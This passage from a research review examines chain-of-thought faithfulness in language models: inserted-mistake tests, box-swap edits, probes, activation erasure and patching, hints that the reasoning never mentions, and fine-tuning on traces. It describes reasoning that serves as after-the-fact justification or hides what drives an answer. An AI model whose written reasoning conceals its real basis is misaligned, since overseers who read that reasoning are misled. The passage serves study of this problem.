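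### The objection that the measure tracks accuracy

A model that is usually right both with and without written reasoning will usually give the same answer both ways, because each question has one correct answer. On the easiest science questions, the large model was right 96% of the time in both conditions, so at least 92% of its answers had to match, whether or not it used its reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a different problem with weak models. They repeated the comparison on three families of open models and noticed that small models often favoured one letter whatever the question. A model that always picks (A) gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but only because of this habit. To correct for it, they shuffled the options and divided:

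normalised rate = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling, without reasoning)

With four options, a model that always picks (A) scores 1, and so does one that guesses at random. A model that is always right scores about 4, because the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time.

After this correction, many small models no longer looked unfaithful, and the measure rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% before. Larger Llama 2 models still changed their answers less often than smaller ones, which agrees with the earlier result. But Bentham and colleagues warn against using the measure to judge faithfulness, because it would make almost any highly accurate model look unfaithful.

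Part of the original finding still holds despite their objection. The eight sets ranked in almost the same order when Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the large model's reasoning as when they cut it short.

Newer measures of faithfulness are also hard to separate from accuracy. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with people's judgements of which reasoning was unfaithful. A wrong answer alone predicted those judgements at least as well as any purpose-built metric, though an AI judge did better. Here the link between accuracy and faithfulness was reversed, with 69% of the unfaithful reasoning leading to wrong answers.

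### Inserted mistakes on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu tested whether the effect of a mistake depends on how hard the task is for the model. They used GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and their main model was Google's Gemma 2 9B. They kept only solutions with the right answer and at least three steps, and altered one step in each, either a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. They then deleted everything after the altered step, let the model continue, and sorted the results into the three outcomes described earlier.

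On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operation. On the other two sets, they inserted a false statement, such as a claim that a wrong option is clearly correct. They did not ask for the answer in a new message, because that would have encouraged the model to solve the problem from the beginning.

The table gives the results in percent for Gemma and two other models.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
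|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
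| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama propagated mistakes more often on sets where they were less accurate. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of mistake stayed the same. Gemma propagated 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

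The columns for bypass and self-correction are less reliable, because the split between them depended on the AI judge's instructions. To check the labels, two people independently classified 500 of Gemma's continuations. They agreed with each other on every case of error propagation, and their labels for error propagation matched the published ones 96% of the time. When they also had to distinguish bypass from self-correction, the match rate fell to 76%, mostly because they labeled continuations as bypass that the judge had labeled as self-correction.

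They also found that the propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard was too high, because the program that extracted the answers sometimes picked up a stray letter "A" and marked a correct answer wrong. In a small random sample, people found propagation in 6 of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The published labels gave 11 for the same BIG-Bench Hard continuations. The order of the three sets is unchanged, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is probably smaller than in the table.

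### Type of mistake or difficulty?

Only GSM8K had altered numbers in the main experiment, so the type of mistake might explain its low rate. Jia and Mu therefore inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions and altered numbers in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table shows how often Gemma propagated each type of mistake.

| Type of mistake | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
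| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of mistake propagated more often on the harder task. Changing how wrong the altered numbers were had little effect. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of mistake.

Those percentages understate how much the type of mistake matters. In multistep arithmetic, switching from false statements to altered numbers raised propagation by 46 points. Multistep arithmetic was also the hardest category in the statistical model, yet false statements propagated less often there than on MMLU. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which involve logic and counting, altered numbers propagated slightly less often than false statements. Altered numbers seem most likely to propagate when the remaining steps calculate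 with them.

Error propagation is also harder to interpret on the harder questions, because Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as propagation, even if it does not follow from the inserted mistake. On four-option questions where a model is right only 36% of the time, many of its right answers may be lucky guesses, and almost any change to the text might turn one into a wrong answer. Continuations that propagated errors did repeat more of the inserted words than those that bypassed them, but on MMLU the figures were only 3.8% and 1.9%. Inserting a harmless rewording at the same place would show how many answers change even without an inserted mistake.

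### The distilled reasoning model

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B propagated few mistakes even on sets where it was often wrong. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think taught the model to check its work. But DeepSeek trained this model to imitate R1's traces, so any such habit would have come from the traces.

The design suggests another explanation. The model first writes a long passage of thinking and then a shorter solution, and the researchers altered only the solution. If the thinking was still in the model's context, the model could take the right answer from there. It would then ignore a mistake in the solution even though it relied completely on its earlier reasoning.

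The comparison is also uneven. Jia and Mu kept only solutions with at least four steps after the thinking, which left 1,603 continuations. The model, which they set to always choose its most probable next token, solved only 38.5% of GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public tests. These results provide little evidence about whether training on reasoning traces makes a model use its thinking.

### A task with a known answer for every edit

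Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, uses a task in which four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model tracks the letters through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the contents of all four boxes after each one. Xin replaces one written state with a different arrangement of the same letters, and the model continues from there. Each edit leads to exactly one predicted answer. The example below has four swaps and an edit at the second step.

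| Step | Correct contents of boxes 1–4 | Contents with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (edited) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | C B D A | C D B A |

An answer of C D B A means the model followed the edit, C B D A means it corrected the mistake, and any other arrangement means it made a new mistake. Following the edit can never produce the correct answer, because applying the same swaps to two different arrangements always gives different results.

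Xin gave 1,800 problems to each of 25 open models, including eight checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. The other models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

Models that could track the boxes reasonably well in writing got 4.1% of the problems with four or more swaps right when they had to answer without writing any steps. Chance is 4.2%, because four letters have 24 possible arrangements. With only two swaps, the accuracy of the instruction-trained Qwen3 models without written steps rose with model size, from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest. With written steps, the largest Qwen3 model was almost always right even after 24 swaps.

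He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, give a theoretical reason why some problems require written steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before producing a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from there. For some tasks, such as tracking certain rearrangements of five objects, they prove that erasing the reasoning eventually reduces accuracy to chance as the problems get longer, however the model was trained. Their proof does not cover Xin's task, which has only four objects, because a fixed number of layers can then be enough in principle. Another model might therefore do better without written steps than the ones Xin tested, which failed.

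### Larger models that depended more on their reasoning

On the box-swap task, larger models followed the edits more often. Between the smallest and largest models, the rate rose from 27% to 98% for Gemma 3 and from 7% to 73% for Llama 3. For Qwen3, Xin also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Qwen3 size | Steps correct, base | Steps correct, further trained | Follows edit, base | Follows edit, further trained |
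|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22% | 23% | 16% | 18% |
| 1.7B | 53% | 93% | 38% | 85% |
| 4B | 97% | 96% | 93% | 91% |
| 8B | 98% | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| 14B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The columns for correct steps show how often a model's own states were right up to the point of the edit. Further training made almost no difference to how often models with 4 billion or more parameters followed the edit. It made a large difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and also greatly improved that model's ability to track the boxes. Xin turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, so these results do not cover the long reasoning that the further training also taught.

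Across all 25 models, how often a model followed the edit correlated almost perfectly with how often it got the steps right (r = 0.99). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that cannot apply swaps correctly cannot carry an edit through to the predicted answer. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. Larger models still followed the edit more often, and Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps, even when those steps are correct.

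That conclusion does not follow, because a small model can still make mistakes after the edit. The 0.6B Qwen3 model with further training returned to the correct states in only 3% of cases. It produced another wrong sequence in 55% and gave no readable answer in 24%. It may have used the edited state and then applied the next swap wrongly. A fairer comparison would measure how often the same model completes the remaining swaps correctly without an edit.

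The result is much clearer for the larger models, which followed nearly every edit and almost never repaired one. Their answers therefore depended on the written states.

### Why low propagation does not prove disuse

Larger models depended less on their reasoning in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues and more in Xin's, but the tasks differed in difficulty. A large model could answer most of the science questions without reasoning, while no model could track four swaps without writing them down. The two-swap problems are between these in difficulty, and Xin expects larger models to depend less on written steps there as they get better at answering directly. The prediction from research on students, that written steps matter less as skill grows, therefore seems to hold only when the added skill lets a model answer without them.

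A second apparent conflict comes from *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested 13 models on completing partial GSM8K math solutions that contained errors. Wrong calculations cut small models' accuracy by 50–60% and large models' accuracy by far less. Xin points out that a mistake in the solution to a word problem usually conflicts with numbers still visible in the question. If someone changes the 18 to 20 in the muffin problem, a capable model only has to halve 36 again, but to correct an edited box state, it would have to redo every earlier swap.

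When a model notices a mistake, it often corrects it by writing more reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered nine reasoning models' chains of thought on problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, and expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" were central to their recovery. Some alterations made the reasoning more than three times as long. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy.

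If a test counts only mistakes that carry through to the answer, a model that openly corrects a mistake would appear to ignore its reasoning, even though its answer may depend on the correction. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to change the correction too.

Models sometimes correct a mistake without writing the correction down. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the thinking of three R1 distillations. In 55–78% of cases on GSM8K problems, the thinking ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. The models corrected the mistake in writing in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43%.

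The researchers argue that the models detected the mistakes internally in these silent recoveries, even though the recoveries look like bypasses. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models could not have solved the problem again from the original wording. They might still have worked out the answer from correct parts of the thinking, which often restates the numbers in the question. Phan and colleagues also found that the same models rarely recovered from mistakes they had made themselves, so reactions to inserted mistakes may be a poor guide to how the models normally use their reasoning.

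Erasing the reasoning avoids some of these problems, because it leaves the model nothing to correct. When He and colleagues erased it on two sets of competition mathematics problems, open reasoning models lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The models therefore needed the content of their reasoning on these problems, although this does not show which steps they used.

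### Separating demonstrations from difficulty

Every prompt in Xin's study contained three worked examples, with two, three and four swaps. Each example listed the full contents of the boxes after every swap, so that each new line followed from the one before. The examples may have taught the models to rely on the previous line, but the models might have done so anyway, because they could not solve the longer problems without it. Xin never removed or varied the examples, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations.

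Jia and Mu tried the base version of Gemma with no demonstrations and with three. The demonstrations raised its accuracy on a small sample of GSM8K from 50% to 76%, but the model still did not write the separate steps that Jia and Mu's test requires. They therefore could not test whether demonstrations made it use its written reasoning.

Even a direct comparison could mislead if it kept only correct solutions, as their experiment did. Suppose a model propagates 10% of inserted mistakes on easy problems and 60% on hard ones, with or without demonstrations. It solves 40 easy problems and 10 hard ones without demonstrations, and the same 40 easy problems and 40 hard ones with them. If one mistake is inserted into each correct solution, the overall propagation rate rises from 20% to 35% only because the model solves more hard problems.

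without demonstrations: (0.10 × 40 + 0.60 × 10) / 50 = 20%

with demonstrations: (0.10 × 40 + 0.60 × 40) / 80 = 35%

Propagation appears to rise from 20% to 35% only because the demonstrations add more hard problems to the set that the researchers test. The model uses its reasoning exactly as before on each kind of problem.

A fair test would use the same problems with and without demonstrations and, where possible, insert the same mistakes into the written steps. It would also measure how often the model can answer each problem without writing anything in both conditions, since demonstrations might make the written steps less necessary. The most informative problems would be ones the model can solve with or without written steps, because it can either use its reasoning or bypass it. On problems it cannot solve without written steps, it may already depend on them so heavily that demonstrations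 can add little.

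## Measurements inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Measuring them can show what information is present at a given point in the text, and changing them can show whether the model uses that information. Researchers have used both methods to study demonstrations and written reasoning separately, but rarely to study the two together.

### Four methods

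Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a fact from a model's activations. A probe might recover the afternoon's muffin count, 18, from the activations at the end of the written reasoning. This would show that the activations contain the number, but not that the model uses it.

A probe reads information from certain directions in activation space, which together form a subspace. To erase the subspace, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along those directions and let the model continue. If this does more damage than an equally large change in random directions, the model was probably using the information.

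The logit lens applies the model's usual conversion from activations to word scores at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last one. This gives a rough idea of which words that layer makes most likely.

Mediation analysis, used to separate the direct and indirect effects of the professor's hint, can also measure how much of an effect passes through a set of activations. To do this, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching.

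### A hidden grid of fruit

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues tested whether demonstrations lead a model to use information it already has (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, 2026). They arranged 16 fruit names on a hidden four-by-four grid and listed 48 to 80 names from a random walk between neighbouring positions. The model saw this list and six pairs of fruits, and had to complete a seventh pair. In every pair, the second fruit was two places from the first, always in the same direction. In one prompt, the walk went from lime to cherry to fig, one of the six pairs was lime and fig, and the correct partner for pear was cucumber.

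The researchers left out questions whose answer appeared exactly two places from the given fruit in the list, so the model could not simply copy it. Each demonstration was another puzzle with its own walk, pairs and answer but no written reasoning, and its fruits were in different positions.

Three Qwen3 models did better with demonstrations than without on all five grid shapes tested, and the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 32. Demonstrations helped even when their grids differed in shape from the grid in the question. GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, got more than 80% of answers right with 32 demonstrations.

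The researchers also trained probes to tell whether two fruits were neighbours on the grid, using only the activations for those fruits in the walk. The probes did about equally well with any number of demonstrations, and much better than probes given random numbers. The models had therefore formed an internal map of the grid from the walk alone, and demonstrations did not improve it. Demonstrations did change the map's position in the activations, since a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the new position makes the map easier for later layers to read.

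### Does the model use the grid?

To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased it from the activations for the walk:

h ← h − Π(h − h̄)

Here h is the activation for one fruit, h̄ is the average over all the fruits, and Π keeps only the part that lies in the subspace found by the probe. The researchers did this at every layer. Because some of the map survived each round, they then trained new probes and repeated the process, 20 times in all. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions outside that subspace and matched the size of the change.

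They measured how far each erasure lowered the log probability of the right answer. A fall of 0.1 means that the probability drops by about a tenth. If G is the fall after erasing the grid and R the fall after erasing random directions, the effect of 16 demonstrations is

Δ = (G₁₆ − R₁₆) − (G₀ − R₀)

For the smallest model on the four-by-four grid, Δ is (0.106 − 0.052) − (0.117 − 0.221) = 0.158. Δ was positive for all 15 combinations of model and grid shape, and statistically significant for 12. The table shows the results averaged over all 15.

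| Prompt | Fall after erasing the grid | Fall after erasing random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.085 | 0.176 | −0.091 |
| 16 demonstrations | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.021 |

Erasing the grid did about as much harm with demonstrations as without. The difference between grid erasure and random erasure changed because random erasure did much less harm with demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues use random erasure to account for the model's sensitivity to any disturbance. On that reading, demonstrations made the models less sensitive to disturbance in general but no less sensitive to losing the grid, so the models must have relied on the grid more. But random directions may also carry other useful information, which the control does not rule out. The evidence is clearest for the 14-billion-parameter model, where erasing the grid did more harm with demonstrations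 on all five shapes. For the two smaller models, it did more harm in only three of ten cases.

Most of the improvement in accuracy may have had little to do with the grid. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the question use up 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that learns to avoid repeats has only three left to choose from. When the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did almost as well. Shuffling made a clear difference only for stronger commercial models, which were not included in the erasure test. Elimination doesn't explain all of the improvement, because when models picked one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more than a third of the time, and more often with demonstrations than without.

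The experiment separates having information from using it, because the probes did equally well while the effect of erasure, relative to the control, changed. It supports only by analogy the idea that demonstrations make a model use its written reasoning, because the models wrote no reasoning and the map represented the question's contents. A direct test would be to locate a model's representation of the 18 in its written working for the muffin problem, then erase that representation with and without demonstrations in the prompt.

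Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found a similar separation in a simpler task. The model saw three-word patterns in which the last word repeated either the first or the second, and had to complete a new one. For patterns of the first kind, Gemma 2 2B was right 17% of the time with one example and 99% of the time with ten. Copying the activations of a few attention components from a ten-example run into the one-example run raised accuracy to 88%. The later parts of the process therefore already worked but needed a stronger signal. This task also involved no written reasoning.

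### Hints inside the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of a hint in reasoning that never mentioned it. They applied the logit lens to the outputs of the attention layers and found places where a hint-related word, such as "Stanford" or "professor", ranked among the top five. This often happened near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", in summarising phrases such as "considering these", and at the start of numbered steps. The numbered steps are the most interesting case because the hint may already have been shaping the argument there, though the logit lens cannot show that it was.

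Their mediation analysis is better evidence on whether the reasoning was only an after-the-fact justification. When the prompt's metadata gave the answer outright, the hint's direct effect was generally larger than its effect through the reasoning, the reverse of the result for the black squares. With the professor's hint, the relative size of the two effects varied by model and question set. The reasoning could therefore be partly a justification for the answer and partly a cause of it. Because this analysis swaps whole texts, it does not show how the hint affects the answer inside the model.

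The reasoning almost never mentioned the black squares, even when the researchers sampled up to 16 responses per question. But Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor's hint in at least one of 16 responses nearly 90% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether the models' answers changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only about 20–40% of this model's answers under the professor's hint. The tests can disagree because, after forgetting a step, the model answers without writing any reasoning. The step may express knowledge that the model needs to answer directly, even if writing it down has no effect on the answer.

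### How demonstrations disturb the reasoning

In *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025), Yan, Shen and colleagues traced errors in written reasoning to particular tokens in a demonstration. In one question, Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12 cupcakes, so she needs 4 pans. Llama 3 8B answered correctly after a demonstration about buying a bike. After a demonstration that mentioned jars holding 160 quarters each, it wrote that Mary had 6 × 160 = 960 sprinkles, enough for 960 / 8 = 120 cupcakes, and answered 10 pans.

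The researchers combined attention weights with gradients to estimate how much each earlier token affected the next one. The 160 strongly influenced the output but had received little information from the surrounding words, so the model may have treated it as a number unrelated to its context. Every line after the mistaken 960 follows from it, which looks like a naturally occurring case of error propagation. Nobody corrected the 960 to see whether the answer would change.

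Average accuracy can hide such effects. When the model was given one demonstration at a time, its accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 4 points across 45 demonstrations, but it gave consistently right or consistently wrong answers to just 198 of the 1,319 questions. Yan and colleagues examined 180 errors and attribute about 60% to distraction by the demonstration. They chose questions that the model answered correctly with more than 90% of the demonstrations, so that share does not apply to errors in general.

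Their remedy stops the model from attending to isolated tokens in the demonstrations when it writes the next token. For Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K and from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, or about 12 and 15 more correct answers respectively. Llama 3 70B hardly improved on either. When the researchers blocked attention to the demonstrations completely, the 8B model wrote its reasoning before the answer less often and began to miss questions it had always answered correctly.

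The demonstrations therefore affected both the form and content of the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues concluded from attention maps that strong models mostly ignore demonstrations. Yan and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the attention and observed the result. However, the two studies used different models, and Cheng's conclusion may hold better for the stronger ones.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein also compared prompts with and without demonstrations, using GSM8K and two small, older Pythia models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. They then copied features from a run with three worked solutions in the prompt into a run with only the question. This raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia 2.8B but had no reliable benefit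 in the 70-million-parameter model.

Chen and colleagues took activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so their experiment did not test their conclusion that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models. Features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts. The researchers think this is because useful information is spread across many features, but this finding also makes it hard to tell which information helped. The experiment shows that demonstrations change activations in a way that can affect the answer, but not that the answer depends on written reasoning.

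### Reading the answer early

Before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, probes described in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) predicted with over 90% accuracy whether it would call an external tool. This might suggest that the reasoning that follows is for show, but some questions plainly need a tool, so a probe could do well by detecting the type of question. The predictions also became less accurate while the model was thinking.

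Probes inside the reasoning can also detect what the model is about to write rather than the answer it will eventually give. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several possible answers, just before it first named a wrong one. The probes identified the name it was about to write 97% of the time, but its eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The eventual answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it in the conclusion. A probe that finds 54 in the muffin working may likewise have found the next number the model was about to write rather than a settled answer.

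This does not explain every early reading. In a separate test on MMLU, Han and colleagues could read Qwen3-8B's final answer from its thinking more easily than the option it was about to mention. The model, task and type of probe all differed, so the cause is unclear.

A simpler check uses only the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes stopping two Qwen2.5 models after each reasoning step on GSM8K problems and asking for the answer. Given only the question, the models were right 1.5% of the time, so they had not worked out the answer in advance. But when they read a completed solution, they tended to take its stated answer instead of following the steps.

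### Where internal and text tests agree

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made the closest comparison of text edits and activation patching by applying both to the same steps. Both tests indicated that most of Qwen3-4B's written steps affected its answers. The gap between the tests was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20 points for two lookups and 7 points for six. Text edits may therefore overstate a model's reliance on its written reasoning most on easy problems.

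Patching may also understate the effect. Patching the original fact in the prompt should have changed every answer, but it changed only 83% of them. Editing the written step changed the answer more often than that, so part of the gap probably comes from patches that did not fully work.

The tests' results differed more for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Patching a step gave the predicted answer in 68% of the puzzles with two lookups but only 30% of those with six, and text edits gave it 9 to 19 percentage points more often. The larger model stayed between 75% and 79% throughout. This fits Xin's finding that larger models followed edited steps more often, though in both studies a small model may just make mistakes after the altered step.

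Patching also suggests in which layers a model reads its reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, it had an effect in the early and middle layers but none by layer 20 of 36. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They gave models finished reasoning with its words scrambled, then patched in activations from a version that kept groups of three words together. Patching layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference between the two versions, and patching later layers recovered much less.

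Their text experiments show that a model can use the content of its reasoning without following the argument. In one set of 1,500 questions, accuracy was 50% with no reasoning and 84% with the full reasoning. It stayed at 84% when the sentences were shuffled and fell only to 70% when all the words were shuffled. Removing explicit statements of the answer made little difference, so the models were not just copying a conclusion.

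## Training experiments: fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, fine-tuning on reasoning traces changes the model's weights. Training a model to imitate traces sometimes makes its answers depend on its written reasoning, but the training objective doesn't require this.

### What imitation rewards

The training loss introduced earlier has one term for the trace, −log p(C | P), and one for the answer, −log p(A | P, C). The trace term is summed over every token of the trace, which can have thousands, while an answer may have only one or two, so nearly all of the training goes into writing the trace. Only the answer term bears on whether the answer depends on the trace, and a model can lower it by getting 54 from either the trace or the question.

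Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, prove a related result for questions about documents. Suppose one model reads the document and answers every training question correctly, while a second ignores the document and has memorized the first model's output for each question. If each question appears with only one document, the two models have the same training loss, even when they imitate whole traces. The same argument applies to the answer term of the loss if the trace replaces the document.

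They illustrate this with a simple model with two possible answers. The question adds u to the original answer's score, and the document adds v if it supports that answer or subtracts v if it supports the other. A score of s gives the original answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The table applies the same formula to the muffin problem, where v is the contribution of the written working.

| | u (question) | v (working) | Probability of 54, working leads to 54 | Probability of 54, working leads to 56 |
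|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly uses the working | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |
| Mostly uses the question | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |

Ordinary training data contains only the first kind of working, so both models have the same loss, but they behave very differently when someone changes the 18 to 20.

The proof shows that a model trained by imitation can ignore its working, but not that imitation encourages this. Copying a number from the previous line is much easier to learn than solving the problem in one step, and memorized answers don't help with new questions. If a model can't solve a type of problem directly, it can lower the answer term on those problems only by reading the working. Imitation might therefore make a model depend on its working as a by-product, mainly on hard problems.

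### Learning to write a trace and learning to use it

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on made-up facts about 1,000 entities, such as their heights or where they work. The models saw every basic fact, but the training questions that combined facts covered only 90% of the entities. The test questions covered the other 10%. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write out the relevant facts first.

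| Task | Right answers, trained on answers only | Right answers, trained on traces | Right traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest or lowest of three entities | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort three entities (partial credit for answers) | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

The bottom row shows that a model can learn to write a trace without learning to use it. The model usually listed the right candidates for each condition but could not name the one that appeared in both lists. It answered perfectly on entities from the training questions, probably because it had learned those answers without comparing the lists.

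Results on the chain task suggest the opposite. A model trained only on answers never got a test question right, so the trace-trained model very likely needed the intermediate entity it had written down. Causal tracing, a method for finding which activations an answer depends on, also showed a clear sequence of dependence for this task, but no clear pattern for the trace-trained models on the first two tasks.

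Pengmei and colleagues also measured how often a right answer followed a wrong trace at different points in training. They took the share of questions with a right answer and subtracted the share with both a right answer and a right trace. On the comparison and sorting tasks, this gap was near zero at first, widened as the models began to answer correctly, and closed only late in training. It was larger and closed later on harder versions of the tasks. The researchers conclude that the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the trace.

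However, the gap is a poor measure of shortcuts. If the trace gives Bob's height as 74 instead of 72, he may still be the tallest, so a model can get the right answer by following a wrong trace. In the sorting task, answers earned partial credit but the combined score required everything to be right, so a gap would appear even if the model took every answer from its trace. Closing the gap also doesn't prove that a model's answers depend on its traces.

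### Traces that end in wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested whether wrong solutions make poor training material, as would be expected if fine-tuning taught models to copy solutions. They had Gemma 2 27B write solutions to training problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

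On GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% on model-written solutions with right answers, and 40% on model-written solutions with wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 39%, 58% and 59%. Right answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Gemma 2 2B reached 36% on it after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong answers. These are the highest test scores at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

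One reason wrong-answer traces help is that most of their steps may be sound. The researchers read ten of them and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten right-answer traces and found four fundamentally flawed. In one, the model counted the same course programmes twice and reached the right total of nine by luck.

To see how much error the models could tolerate, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B write deliberately flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with traces that reached the right answer. As the flawed share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma 2 2B's best score on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The model had scored 12% before fine-tuning. So the content of the steps matters, even if the final answer often makes little difference.

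The other proposed reason is familiar wording, which Zhao and colleagues also suggested for demonstrations. Fine-tuning on human solutions paraphrased by Gemma 2 27B, instead of the originals, raised Gemma 2 2B's MATH score from 17% to 20% and the 9B version's from 30% to 37%. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the model than the originals, so they may also have helped in some other way.

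These scores all measure accuracy, not whether the models depend on their written reasoning. Training on wrong-answer traces could increase that dependence. Suppose a trace contains the line 36 + 18 = 56 and ends with the answer 56. A model that computes the answer from the question alone will give 54 a high probability, so its loss on 56 will be high. A model that takes the answer from the last line of the trace will have a low loss. This trace therefore favours using the written reasoning, whereas a correct trace favours neither method. Chandra and colleagues did not insert mistakes into the trained models' reasoning, so it is unknown whether training had this effect.

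### Distilled models and their base family

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether a model settles on its answer at about the point where its text states it. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. After each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer. They counted a step as aligned if this probability was above 30% and the text had already stated the answer, or if neither was true. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, an average of 61.9% of steps were aligned.

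Distillation had no consistent effect on this figure. Alignment fell by 0.5 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 at 32 billion. Excluding one benchmark reduces the fall at 32 billion to 1.2 points. The Qwen2.5 models had also received their own instruction training, so the models in each pair differ in more than distillation.

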